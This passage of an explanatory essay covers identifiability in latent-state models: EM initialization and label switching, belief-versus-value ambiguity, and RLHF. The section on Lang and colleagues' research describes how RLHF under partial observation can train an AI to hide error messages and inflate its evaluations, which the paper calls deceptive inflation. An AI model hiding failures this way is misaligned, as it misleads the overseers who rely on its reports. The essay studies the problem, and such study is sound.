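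Software often draws the starting guess at random, using a number called the seed. If positive and negative starts are equally likely, "state 1" will be the high-reading condition for half of all seeds and the low-reading one for the rest. An agent with utility 1 in state 1 will therefore pursue one goal or its opposite, depending on the seed.

By the usual standards of statistics, EM works very well here. Daskalakis and colleagues show that if the true mean is one standard deviation from zero, EM brings the error below 1% in ten steps, even from an infinitely large starting guess. Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016) prove a similar guarantee for several sensors in *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*. Whether state 1's true mean is θ* or −θ*, EM converges to whichever of the two has a positive inner product with the starting guess. Suppose θ* is (2, 1). A start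 at (−0.1, 0.3) has inner product 0.1 with θ* and leads to (2, 1), while a start at (−0.2, 0.3) has inner product −0.1 and leads to (−2, −1).

Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, study starting guesses already close to one solution. If the states are far enough apart, EM converges quickly from any guess whose distance from θ* is at most a quarter of θ*'s length. They note that mixtures are identifiable only up to renaming, and say this will be "resolved by appropriate initialization conditions" in their examples. With a labelled utility, whoever picks the starting guess therefore also picks the state that the agent values. A designer who knows which condition they want can choose the guess accordingly, but a random starting guess leaves the valued state to chance.

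### Three or more states

With three or more states, EM's starting values can also determine whether it finds the right states. Suppose a creature has three equally common conditions with mean readings of 0, 10 and 100, all with variance 1, and the model knows everything except the means. If EM starts with one state near 0 and two near 100, it assigns the readings around 0 and 10 to the first state, whose mean moves to 5. The other two states stay at about 100, because the readings near 10 are much closer to 5 than to 100.

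If EM draws its three starting means from the data, there is a 2/9 probability that one falls in the lower group and two fall near 100. In that case, the average log-likelihood per reading is about −10.6, compared with −2.5 for the true means. If the creature is comfortable when the readings are near 0 and suffering when they are near 10, the fitted model has no state that corresponds to suffering. A treatment that moved the creature from suffering to comfort would leave the shares of all three fitted states unchanged.

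Jin and colleagues use this arrangement, with one fitted state covering two real ones, to prove that local maxima can be arbitrarily bad. To show that random starts usually fail, they construct a mixture whose states form two distant groups, each made up of two smaller groups, and so on. EM never moves a fitted state between groups if both groups have one at the start. It can therefore succeed only if the starting guess puts the right number of fitted states in each group at every level, or leaves one side of a group empty.

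For this construction, the probability of such a start is 0.5 with 4 states, about 0.076 with 8 and about 0.0012 with 16. With M states, EM fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM) for some positive constant c, so the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with M. The theorem proves only that such mixtures exist. The states in a real data set may be arranged more favourably, but the example shows that many runs can all miss the best solution.

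Most positive results for larger mixtures assume a good start. The earlier guarantees listed in *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) require either a particular initialization or a guess close to the true means. In *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead fit more states than the true mixture has. They study gradient EM, which updates the means with a small gradient step instead of a full maximization. If the m real states are equally common and far enough apart, fitting a number of states proportional to m log m is enough for gradient EM to recover the true distribution from a random start with high probability.

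Fitting extra states helps because each real state is then more likely to start with a fitted one nearby. With five equally common real states, five random starting means cover all of them only 4% of the time, ten cover them 52% of the time, and fifteen 83%. Zhou and colleagues ran gradient EM 35 times for each of many combinations of real and fitted states, and models with more fitted states recovered the truth more often.

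For an objective, this exchanges one problem for another, since surplus states can split a condition that the agent values.

### When the states overlap or there are too many

EM also slows down when two states produce similar readings. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, in the symmetric example, if EM starts from an estimate larger than the true mean μ, each step multiplies the error by at most exp(−μ²/2). This guarantees a hundredfold reduction within 3 steps when μ = 2 and within 37 steps when μ = 0.5.

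The extreme case is a creature with only one condition, whose readings follow N(0, 1), and a model that still gives it two equally common states with means m and −m. The correct estimate is m = 0. Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, found that each step changes m to approximately

m/(1 + m²).

The closer m is to zero, the less it moves. Going from 1 to 0.1 takes about 50 steps, and going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 5,000 more.

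A stopping rule can easily end this slow run before it converges, a risk that *An Overview of Mixture Models* warns about for slow runs in general. If EM stops when a step raises the average log-likelihood per reading by less than one millionth, it will stop with m near 0.1 or −0.1, even with unlimited data. The model will then seem to contain two conditions, although the creature has only one, and an agent that values state 1 will try to raise or lower the readings, depending on the seed.

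Running EM for longer removes only part of the error. With n readings from each of d sensors, Dwivedi and colleagues show that the remaining error is of order (d/n)^(1/4), which EM reaches after about (n/d)^(1/2) steps. Halving this error takes 16 times as much data, instead of the usual 4 times. If the model fixes the two shares at unequal values, such as 0.3 and 0.7, EM is fast again and the error has the usual order (d/n)^(1/2). But they also found the slow rate in simulations of several other mixtures with surplus states, including some with unknown shares.

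*Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (2025) reports the same contrast between balanced and unbalanced models for mixtures of regressions, and lists guarantees for larger models with surplus components as an open problem. Assylbekov, Legg and Pak (2025) prove in *Learning Overspecified Gaussian Mixtures Exponentially Fast with the EM Algorithm* that EM converges rapidly in special cases where the fitted means form a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle, and the shares satisfy a further condition.

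Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, attribute the slowdown to the shape of the likelihood. If two equally common fitted states should both have mean 0, moving both means to 0.1 lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.005. Moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 lowers it by only about 0.000025, because the errors nearly cancel. The likelihood is therefore almost flat in the direction that separates the copies.

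Wang and colleagues' method takes several short gradient steps and then a long one, whose length depends on how far the fit is from the best possible value. In a simplified version of the problem, each long step removes a quarter of the error, so eight of them reduce it about tenfold. They conclude that the slowdown comes from the algorithm and isn't inherent in having surplus states. But a faster algorithm doesn't reduce sampling error, so a model fitted to limited data may still show two states where there is one.

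### What repeated fits can reveal

Fitting a model from many starting points, the check described earlier, can reveal these problems, but only with enough starts. If each start has a 0.1 probability of finding the best solution, 35 starts all miss it 2.5% of the time, but if that probability is 0.0012, they all miss it 96% of the time. The starts must also differ, since runs that share a default starting guess will agree whether or not the data determine the answer.

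The next step is to compare the likelihoods and set aside any run whose likelihood is clearly lower than the best. If the gap is small, it helps to continue both runs with a stricter stopping rule. If the gap then closes, it was due to slow convergence. Otherwise, the runs have reached different peaks.

Different peaks may be nearly tied only because there is too little data. If one model's expected log-likelihood is higher by 0.002 per reading, its expected lead is 2 after 1,000 readings and 20 after 10,000. But observationally equivalent models will have equal likelihoods no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected.

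One can then match the states across the runs with the highest likelihood. Suppose one run gives means of −2 and 2 with shares of 0.3 and 0.7, and another gives 2.01 and −1.99 with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. State 1 of the first run matches state 2 of the second, and the runs differ only in how the states are labeled. If a model has surplus states, several states in one run may correspond to a single state in another. Zhou and colleagues compare such groups by their total share, their average mean and the spread of their means. For example, states with means of 2.01 and 1.99 and shares of 0.5 and 0.2 together match a single state with mean 2 and share 0.7.

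The last step is to compare the recommended policies from the different runs, first with the utility function as written and then with each utility moved to the matching state. In the earlier treatment example, the recommendations conflict in the first comparison and agree in the second. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Likelihoods | Policies with the utility as written | Policies after matching | Likely explanation |
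|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Same or different | Same or different | Optimization failed in the lower runs |
| Equal | Different | Same | The utility depends on arbitrary names |
| Equal | Different | Different | The utility depends on something else that the data don't determine |
| Equal | Same | Same | The runs reveal no problem for these policies |

Agreement after matching doesn't show that the first run attached the utility to the right state.

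The runs can agree on the policies even when the model is not identifiable, as in the earlier example with a single alarm. But a few runs cover only some of the equivalent models, so Kasy's method of bounding the difference between two policies is a stronger test where feasible.

One can find the renaming problem with a single fit by exchanging the names and recomputing the policies. Repeated fitting is more useful for finding unexpected ambiguities.

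### Refitting as data arrive

An agent that keeps learning has to refit its model, and each new fit can change the states' names. Suppose the agent in the treatment example refits every night from a new random start, and its treatment takes effect within the day. On about half the days, "state 1" is the low-reading condition and the agent treats the creature, while on the other days it is the high-reading condition and the agent withholds treatment.

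The problem is not visible in the agent's own figures. Its model gives an expected utility of 0.6 on treatment days and 0.7 on the others, an average of 0.65. But the creature is in the low-reading condition 45% of the time and the high-reading condition 55% of the time, so the agent does worse than its model predicts, whichever condition the designer had in mind. Someone who watched the sensor would see the average reading jump between −0.4 and 0.8.

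The simplest remedy is a warm start, where each fit begins from the previous night's estimates. In the symmetric example, any positive start leads to the positive solution, so the states keep their names even if the true mean drifts from 2 to 2.6. The guarantee from Balakrishnan and colleagues also supports warm starts with several sensors, provided the states remain well separated and change little between fits. If the states become hard to tell apart for a while, the estimated difference between them may shrink until it is mostly noise. When they separate again, the inner product of the estimated and true differences could have either sign, so the names may switch.

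A warm start also preserves mistakes. If the first fit put one state at 5 and two at 100, later warm starts will probably do the same. The agent should add some fresh starts each night and adopt a fresh solution if its likelihood is clearly higher. Before using it, the agent has to match the new states to the old ones, for example by classifying the same readings with both models. If the old model put 300 readings in state 1 and the new one puts 290 of them in state 2, the utility assigned to state 1 should move to state 2.

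Even then, the name stays with the same readings, which may come to indicate a different condition. Suppose a technician replaces the creature's sensor and connects the new one backwards, so that every reading changes sign. If both conditions are equally common, readings of 2 and −2 are as frequent as before. A warm start keeps m at 2, the likelihood doesn't change, and both models classify the old readings the same way. But "state 1" now refers to the opposite condition, and the agent can't discover this from the readings alone.

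## Learning the values from people who also infer the state

A designer who can't write down a utility function may try to infer one from people's choices. But those people usually can't see the hidden state either, so their choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. The utility function can then be non-identifiable even if everyone agrees on what the hidden states are and what to call them.

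### Choices mix beliefs with values

Suppose an animal is unwell because of either an injury or an infection, and two keepers choose between treatments. The first keeper thinks the two conditions are equally likely and that a unit of relief matters equally in both. The keeper's probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the stakes, meaning the value of a unit of relief in each condition, are (1, 1). The second keeper has probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and stakes (0.625, 2.5), so this keeper thinks an infection is less likely but that relieving one matters four times as much. If a treatment brings x units of relief to an injured animal and y units to an infected one, the keepers value it at

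0.5 × 1 × x + 0.5 × 1 × y = 0.5x + 0.5y,

0.8 × 0.625 × x + 0.2 × 2.5 × y = 0.5x + 0.5y.

In general, a person's choices reveal only the product of probability and stake in each state, up to a common factor. Suppose a person has probabilities p and stakes u. Someone with any other probabilities q that rule out no state will make the same choice as that person from any set of treatments if their stake in each state s is u_s p_s/q_s.

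Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so the bets she accepts don't reveal how likely she thinks his recovery is. The traditional solution is to assume that money has the same utility in every state, which leaves only one possible set of beliefs. Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, admitted in letters to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but he was willing to accept it until someone found a better approach.

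The ambiguity matters when an agent takes its values from people and its beliefs from somewhere else. Suppose that, for the first keeper, a bandage brings 1 unit of relief to an injured animal and none to an infected one, while an antibiotic brings 3 units to an infected animal and none to an injured one. The second keeper has different stakes, but both value the antibiotic at 1.5 and the bandage at 0.5, so both choose the antibiotic. An agent with a better model of animal disease gives injury a probability of 0.9. The bandage is then worth 0.9 and the antibiotic 0.3 under the first keeper's stakes, but 0.56 and 0.75 under the second's. The agent can't tell from the keepers' past choices which stakes are right, so it doesn't know which treatment they would want if they had its beliefs.

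An agent that only adds new evidence to the keepers' beliefs can avoid the problem. If a thermometer reading is nine times as likely with an injury as with an infection, Bayes' rule makes the ratio of the two products nine times larger for both keepers, whatever their original beliefs. Both would now choose the bandage. The agent can therefore multiply each product by the likelihood of the evidence in that state, without separating probability from stake. But it then retains the keepers' prior beliefs, including any mistakes.

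### Replies that add data or assumptions

One way to separate beliefs from values is to ask about hypothetical situations. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have if the states had some given probabilities. For example, if both keepers were asked to assume that injury and infection are equally likely, the first would still give the conditions equal weight, while the second would give infection four times the weight of injury. However, Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that the 1983 system depends on arbitrarily chosen hypothetical probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They show that an earlier set of axioms by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. Schervish, Seidenfeld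 and Kadane took a related approach in 1990, letting people compare lotteries that pay out in different states.

Other replies use richer real choices. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, designed an experiment that approximates a person's beliefs more closely as the payments grow. Tsakas notes that this makes the experiment either extremely expensive or hypothetical. The economist Jacques Drèze proposed using cases where people can influence the state, but this doesn't work for a state that already holds, such as an existing infection. A more recent method uses the choices a person makes after receiving many independent signals, but such signals are hard to obtain for a one-off event.

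Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that if people's attitudes to unknown probabilities lead them to violate expected utility theory, their choices often determine both their beliefs and their utilities. In some other models of this kind, choices still don't determine both.

Tsakas's own solution adds a second uncertain fact, called a proxy, that the person doesn't care about once the original state is known. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial without knowing it, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he recovers, she doesn't care which he got. One can then offer her two bets. The first pays if he recovers and had the drug, and the second pays if he recovers and a random draw with a known probability succeeds. Both pay only if he recovers, so the value she places on money in that state doesn't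 affect her choice between them. The draw probability that makes her indifferent is her belief that he had the drug, given that he recovers.

Suppose this probability is 2/3, and similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed give 4/11. If r is her overall probability of recovery, her beliefs must satisfy

(2/3)r + (4/11)(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r = 0.45. Her probability of recovery with the placebo is then 0.45 × (1/3)/0.5 = 0.3, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The method fails if she thinks the drug has no effect, because both conditional probabilities are then 0.5 and any r satisfies the equation. It also fails if the drug has side effects that she cares about.

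Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The bets still require someone to find out which state occurred. It is easy to find out whether a patient recovered from paralysis, but if nobody can ever establish whether a creature was suffering, a bet that pays only if it was suffering can't be settled. Hypothetical questions don't have this limitation, but their answers are reliable only to the extent that people can predict their own choices.

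### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

AI developers often infer people's values using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators compare pairs of behaviours, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the AI learns to maximize that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what RLHF can learn when the evaluators don't see everything the AI did.

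In their model, a behaviour is a sequence of states, and its return G is the sum of the rewards for those states, possibly discounted over time. An evaluator who sees two whole sequences prefers the first with probability

σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better one. With enough comparisons, these probabilities reveal every difference between returns. The return function is then known up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

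Now suppose the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. Lang and colleagues represent the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each possible sequence of observations and a column for each possible sequence of states. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives to that state sequence after seeing those observations. Multiplying B by the list of returns gives the expected return for each observation sequence, and the evaluator compares these expected returns.

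Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it rewards the AI for producing logs that look good. Lang and colleagues assume that each state always produces the same observation. They prove that if RLHF chooses a suboptimal policy, and a truly optimal policy would look worse to the evaluator, then the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to the optimal one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the optimal policy and makes the evaluator overestimate its return by more. It shows overjustification if it gives up some true return and makes the evaluator underestimate its return by less. For example, an employee overjustifies by spending a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week.

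A better algorithm could take the evaluator's beliefs into account. If it knew B exactly, it could separate the two keepers by dividing each product by the known probability. But an evaluator's judgment of a log is a sum over all the state sequences that might have produced it, and the algorithm can't recover the separate terms from that sum alone.

To find out what remains uncertain, Lang and colleagues use a second matrix, Γ, which turns rewards into returns. It has a row for each state sequence and a column for each state, and its entries count how often the sequence visits the state, with any discounting. The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some reward function can produce. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that average out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log. With unlimited comparisons, a return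 function G̃ explains the feedback exactly as well as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the ranking of policies. Otherwise, different return functions that fit the feedback may recommend different policies, and some of them can be arbitrarily bad by the evaluator's true standards.

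### Two installation tasks

In the first of two simplified examples, an AI installs a program and can then try to install a second one that depends on it, either openly or with an option that hides error messages. Installing the first program adds 1 to the return and installing the second adds 10, while a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If the second installation has a 0.5 chance of success, the expected return is 3.5 for installing it openly, 3 for hiding errors, and 1 for stopping after the first program.

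A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the first program. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, they value the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. This is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so standard RLHF trains the AI to hide its errors.

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs isn't enough to prevent this, because a successful installation produces the same log with or without the option that hides errors. The feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, rewards of −90 for success without the option and 110 for success with it fit the feedback as well as rewards of 10 for both. An AI trained on the −90 and 110 rewards would use the option every time.

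In the second example, a successful installation adds nothing to the log unless the AI asks for a long report, which the evaluator doesn't want to read. A success without the report therefore produces the same log as stopping after the first program. This is the only log that could have come from two different sequences of states, and the feedback still determines the return of each sequence.

To see why, consider three other sequences. The AI can do nothing at all, fail visibly by trying the second program first, or install the first program and then fail visibly on the second. Each produces its own log, so the feedback reveals its return. Since returns are sums of rewards for states, the return for stopping after the first program equals

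(first program, then failure) + (nothing) − (failure straight away).

Suppose this comes to 1, and the evaluator values the ambiguous log at 5.5 and gives silent success a probability of 0.9. If a silent success is worth v, then 0.9v + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so v = 6. Feedback on other logs provides the extra equation needed to find v. In the first example, no other log involves either kind of success, so the feedback cannot determine their values separately.

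Lang and colleagues tested both tasks with a simulated evaluator. They compared standard RLHF with a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief after a log that shows only the first program | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 that the AI hid a failure | Install, hiding errors | Install, hiding errors | Install openly |
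| Errors can be hidden | 0.1 | 0.9 that the AI hid a failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| Success is silent | 0.5 | 0.9 that the AI succeeded | Stop | Install silently | Install silently |
| Success is silent | 0.5 | 0.1 that the AI succeeded | Install with a long report | Install silently | Install silently |

Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version with known beliefs found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, since the ambiguity is still present there. They could predict the other two successes, which are in the task without ambiguity. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than standard RLHF, so modelling the evaluator correctly can make the result worse if the algorithm picks one of those functions.

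Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but how small the resulting errors are depends on B. Suppose that in the silent task the algorithm overestimates the evaluator's probability of success by 0.02. It infers that silent success is worth 5.89 instead of 6 if the true probability is 0.9, but only 5.17 if it is 0.1, because at the lower probability the evaluator's judgment of the log depends mostly on the value of stopping.

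### Modelling what evaluators notice

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability, since people don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of states. The true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength times the weight the evaluator gives it. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but computed with the strengths the evaluator believes the features have.

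The feedback then can't rule out any change in the weights that leaves all the ratings the same. Such a change is harmless if it also leaves all the true returns the same. This is guaranteed if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a linear combination of the features the evaluator saw in the examples.

For instance, suppose an evaluator rates several pieces of code, one of which has a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. The ratings then contain no information about the weight of vulnerabilities, so even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities can fit them perfectly. Suppose the evaluator then notices a vulnerability in another piece and rates that piece −4, but rates an otherwise similar piece 1. The weight must then be −5, and the algorithm can correct the rating of the piece with the unnoticed vulnerability from 1 to its true return of −4.

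The same reasoning suggests that if keepers object to pain wherever they recognize it, an agent could learn from obvious cases how much weight they give to pain, then apply that weight to animals that hide their pain. But Lang and Forré assume that the algorithm knows the true features of every behaviour. A security expert can check code for vulnerabilities, whereas the agent would need a model to infer which quiet animals are in pain. If several equivalent models disagree about this, the agent won't know which animals to treat, even if it has learned the right weight for pain.

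The algorithm also needs to know which features the evaluator uses and which they believe to be present. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by using a richer model that covers the evaluator's true one: for any weights in the true model, the richer model has weights that produce the same ratings and the same true returns. If the ratings leave no ambiguity in the richer model, any of its weights that reproduce the ratings give the right returns, even if its features differ from the evaluator's.

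But a richer model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may have more. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The evaluator cares only about where the hand is relative to the button, and views the grid from below, so a scene looks the same as its vertical mirror image. A model that treats every position separately covers the evaluator's model, but it allows a reward function that rewards pressing in one scene and penalizes it equally in the mirror image. The evaluator would expect the reward and penalty to cancel, so the feedback can't rule out this reward function. Requiring symmetrical scenes to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers the evaluator's.

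For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest that future experiments use the internal representations of large AI models as the richer set of features. Research on sparse autoencoders, which translate such representations into features that people can interpret, makes them hopeful that human concepts are linear combinations of these features. However, a representation rich enough to include every human concept may leave a lot of ambiguity unless the evaluators rate a very varied set of examples.

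### When evaluators want opposite things

The discussion so far assumes one evaluator with one set of values. RLHF usually combines feedback from many people, so each person's values are another hidden variable. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that comparisons of two options may not be enough to determine how these values vary across people.

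They describe each response by a list of features ψ and each user by a preference vector b, and a response's value to the user is the inner product of the two. Suppose half of the users have preference vector b and the other half have −b. If each user compares one pair of responses, the share who prefer the first is

½σ(b·(ψ₁ − ψ₂)) + ½σ(−b·(ψ₁ − ψ₂)) = ½,

because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. Every comparison splits 50:50, whatever b is. A population with two strongly opposed groups produces the same data as one in which nobody cares, even with infinitely many users.

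Adding a third option can separate these cases. Suppose three responses score 1, 0 and −1 on one feature, such as playfulness. Neither group likes the response that scores 0 best, so fewer people choose it when preferences are stronger.

| Preferences of the two groups | Share choosing the first of any two responses | Share choosing the middle of three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody cares) | 50% | 33% |
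| 1 and −1 | 50% | 24% |
| 2 and −2 | 50% | 12% |

More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that if infinitely many users each make one choice among at least three options, their choices determine the whole distribution of preferences. The result assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the responses' features vary freely in every direction around zero, and that the options users see don't depend on their preferences. The distribution's moments (the averages of its powers) must also determine it, as they do for most common distributions.

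To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward model. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, assumes that there are K types of user. It estimates the probability that each user belongs to each type, then trains one language model per type, weighting each user by that probability. Suppose two types are equally common, and a user's choices have probability 0.56 under the first type's model and 0.20 under the second's. In the next round of training, that user's choices get a weight of 0.74 for the first model and 0.26 for the second. Because EM's result depends on where it starts, Chidambaram and colleagues start with groups from a simpler clustering method.

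They tested this on phrases that describe personality traits, such as "act wild and crazy". They simulated three groups of users, making up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. The first two groups had exactly opposite preferences. Each user in the population made only one choice. The table shows how accurately the trained model best suited to each group predicted that group's preferences.

| Method | First group | Opposite group | Third group |
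|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| One model for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| Separate models, true groups known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but slightly lowered it for the third group. For that group, a single model for everyone did better than either version of EM-DPO. When measured by how strongly the model favoured the preferred phrase, choices among three were better for all three groups. Even for the opposed groups, accuracy remained far below what was possible when the true groups were known. Identifiability guarantees that unlimited data would reveal the groups, but a single choice per user contains little information about that user's group.

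Three-way choices are necessary only if each user provides very little data, a condition the paper's subtitle, "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", omits. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied comparisons between two options determine a user's preference vector b. The log-odds of each comparison give one linear equation for b, so with d features, d linearly independent comparisons are enough if their probabilities are known. The researchers consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have very many features.

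In simpler cases, far fewer comparisons can be enough. If preferences are 2 and −2, and each user compares two pairs whose scores differ by 1, 79% of users will favour the higher score both times or the lower score both times, compared with 50% if nobody cares about the score. If there are two types of user and everyone answers the same three binary questions, the earlier result about three alarms applies as long as the types differ on every question.

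Another of the paper's experiments supports this. The researchers simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 survey questions by choosing between two options. EM-DPO's accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.77, within 0.03 of the accuracy of models trained with each user's country known. But there was little to gain from finding the groups, since a single model for everyone scored between 0.68 and 0.75 and was slightly better for Indonesia and Mexico.

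Even if the data show two opposed groups, they may not show why the groups disagree. Suppose all the keepers in a zoo want their animals to be free of pain, but half take stillness as a sign of comfort and half as a sign of pain. When they compare videos, the first half will prefer still animals and the second half active ones, like users with preferences b and −b. EM-DPO would treat this as a difference in values and train a model for each group. Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a way to combine such models into one that treats the groups fairly, but a compromise would be a mistake here, because the keepers want the same thing and at least one group is wrong about the animals. If the keepers instead compared treatments for an animal whose condition a vet had established, those who differed only in their beliefs would agree.

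## Constraining the model

When several models fit equally well, a designer can add a rule that only some of them satisfy. The rule may specify which state comes first, how latent coordinates affect the sensors, or what shape a hidden distribution has. The data can't confirm the choice, because the models the rule excludes fit just as well as those it keeps. How useful the rule is depends on what the designer knows from other sources.

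### Putting the states in order

Numbering hidden categories by some feature keeps their labels from being swapped. The statisticians Sylvia Richardson and Peter Green suggested in 1997 ordering the components of a mixture of normal distributions so that μ₁ < μ₂ < … < μ_K, where μ_k is the mean of component k. Zhu and Fan (2018), in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models*, call such constraints the simplest method and point out that they amount to changing the prior. For the creature with mean readings of −2 and 2, "state 1" is then always the low-reading condition, so "utility 1 in state 1" becomes a well-defined objective.

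Requiring state 1 to have the lower mean in each posterior draw works well if the means are far apart compared with the uncertainty about them. Suppose two conditions have shares of 0.3 and 0.7, and an observer who could keep track of them would have independent normal posteriors for their means, centred on 0 and 0.5 respectively, each with standard deviation 0.5. In 24% of draws, the second condition has the lower mean and is therefore labelled state 1. The estimated gap between the means is then 0.70 instead of 0.5, and the estimated share of state 1 is 0.40 instead of 0.3. Even if both posteriors were centred on 0, the ordered means would be 0.56 apart on average.

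Ordering by an uninformative feature does more damage. Suppose the two conditions look alike on one sensor but average −3 and 3 on another. If the designer orders the states by the first sensor, the states will be labeled one way in about half of the draws and the other way in the rest. Averaging over the draws then puts both states at 0 on the second sensor, which is true of neither. Lee and colleagues warn that the constraint usually cuts across several peaks of the posterior, so the posterior mean can land where there is hardly any probability. They add that the constraint can stop a sampler from converging, but sampling without it and ordering the draws afterwards avoids this. Zhu and Fan note that it becomes hard to know which feature to use when there are many sensors.

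Ordering the states by share is risky for an agent whose actions change the shares. Suppose "state 1" means the rarer state. Without treatment, this is the low-reading condition, with a share of 0.3. Treatment raises the low-reading condition's share to 0.6, so the rarer state becomes the high-reading condition, with a share of 0.4. Someone who orders the states separately with and without treatment will compare 0.3 with 0.4 and conclude that treatment helps, although the two figures describe different conditions.

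An asymmetric prior is a softer constraint. Suppose the prior for the mean of state 1 is normal and centred on −1, the prior for state 2 is centred on 1, and both have standard deviation 2. With enough readings, the posterior concentrates around two solutions, (−2, 2) and (2, −2). They have the same likelihood, but the prior density is e² ≈ 7.4 times higher at the first, so state 1 is the low-reading condition with probability 0.88. More readings won't change this probability. The agent is no longer indifferent, since its expected utility is 0.58 with treatment and 0.35 without it.

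If the designer has good reason to think the valued condition produces low readings, the 0.88 can represent that belief. If they chose the prior only to stop the labels from switching, the agent is acting on a belief that nobody holds. An asymmetric prior on the shares can also distort the shares themselves when the data don't determine them, as with two binary alarms.

### Coordinates that affect different sensors

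Ordering can't undo the rotation that LeJEPA leaves undetermined. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a controller that changes this coordinate moves both.

DSReg uses the fact that the two objects appear in different parts of the image. The footprint of a latent coordinate is the set of observed variables it affects. Suppose the cup's position affects image regions 1, 2 and 3, and the knife's position affects regions 3, 4 and 5, so the two footprints have six entries in total. If the latent coordinates are rotated by an eighth of a turn, each new coordinate moves both objects and affects all five regions, which raises the total to ten. DSReg searches for the rotation with the smallest total.

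Let h be the encoder's output, x_r the r-th observed variable, R a rotation or reflection, and z̃ = Rh the new coordinates. DSReg minimizes the number of pairs (r, i) for which the derivative ∂x_r/∂z̃_i is nonzero on a set of states with positive probability. Zheng and colleagues prove that the minimum recovers the true coordinates up to order and sign if LeJEPA has already recovered the state up to a rotation and two further conditions hold.

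One condition, Structural Diversity, is that no two latent coordinates have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. For example, if lighting affects all five regions and the cup affects three, the footprint sizes add up to eight for the true coordinates and ten for a mixture. Earlier sparsity conditions excluded cases like this. If two coordinates affect the same variables, however, mixing them leaves the total unchanged, and the method can recover only the pair as a whole.

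The other condition rules out effects that cancel. Suppose x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. The footprints of z₁ and z₂ have three entries in total. If the coordinates are instead (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the first affects both observations and the second affects only x₂. The total is again three, so the criterion doesn't distinguish the two coordinate systems. Such exact ties require linear observations. In simulations, Zheng and colleagues gradually replaced linear observations with nonlinear ones, and recovery was already good when the nonlinear part had a weight of about 0.1.

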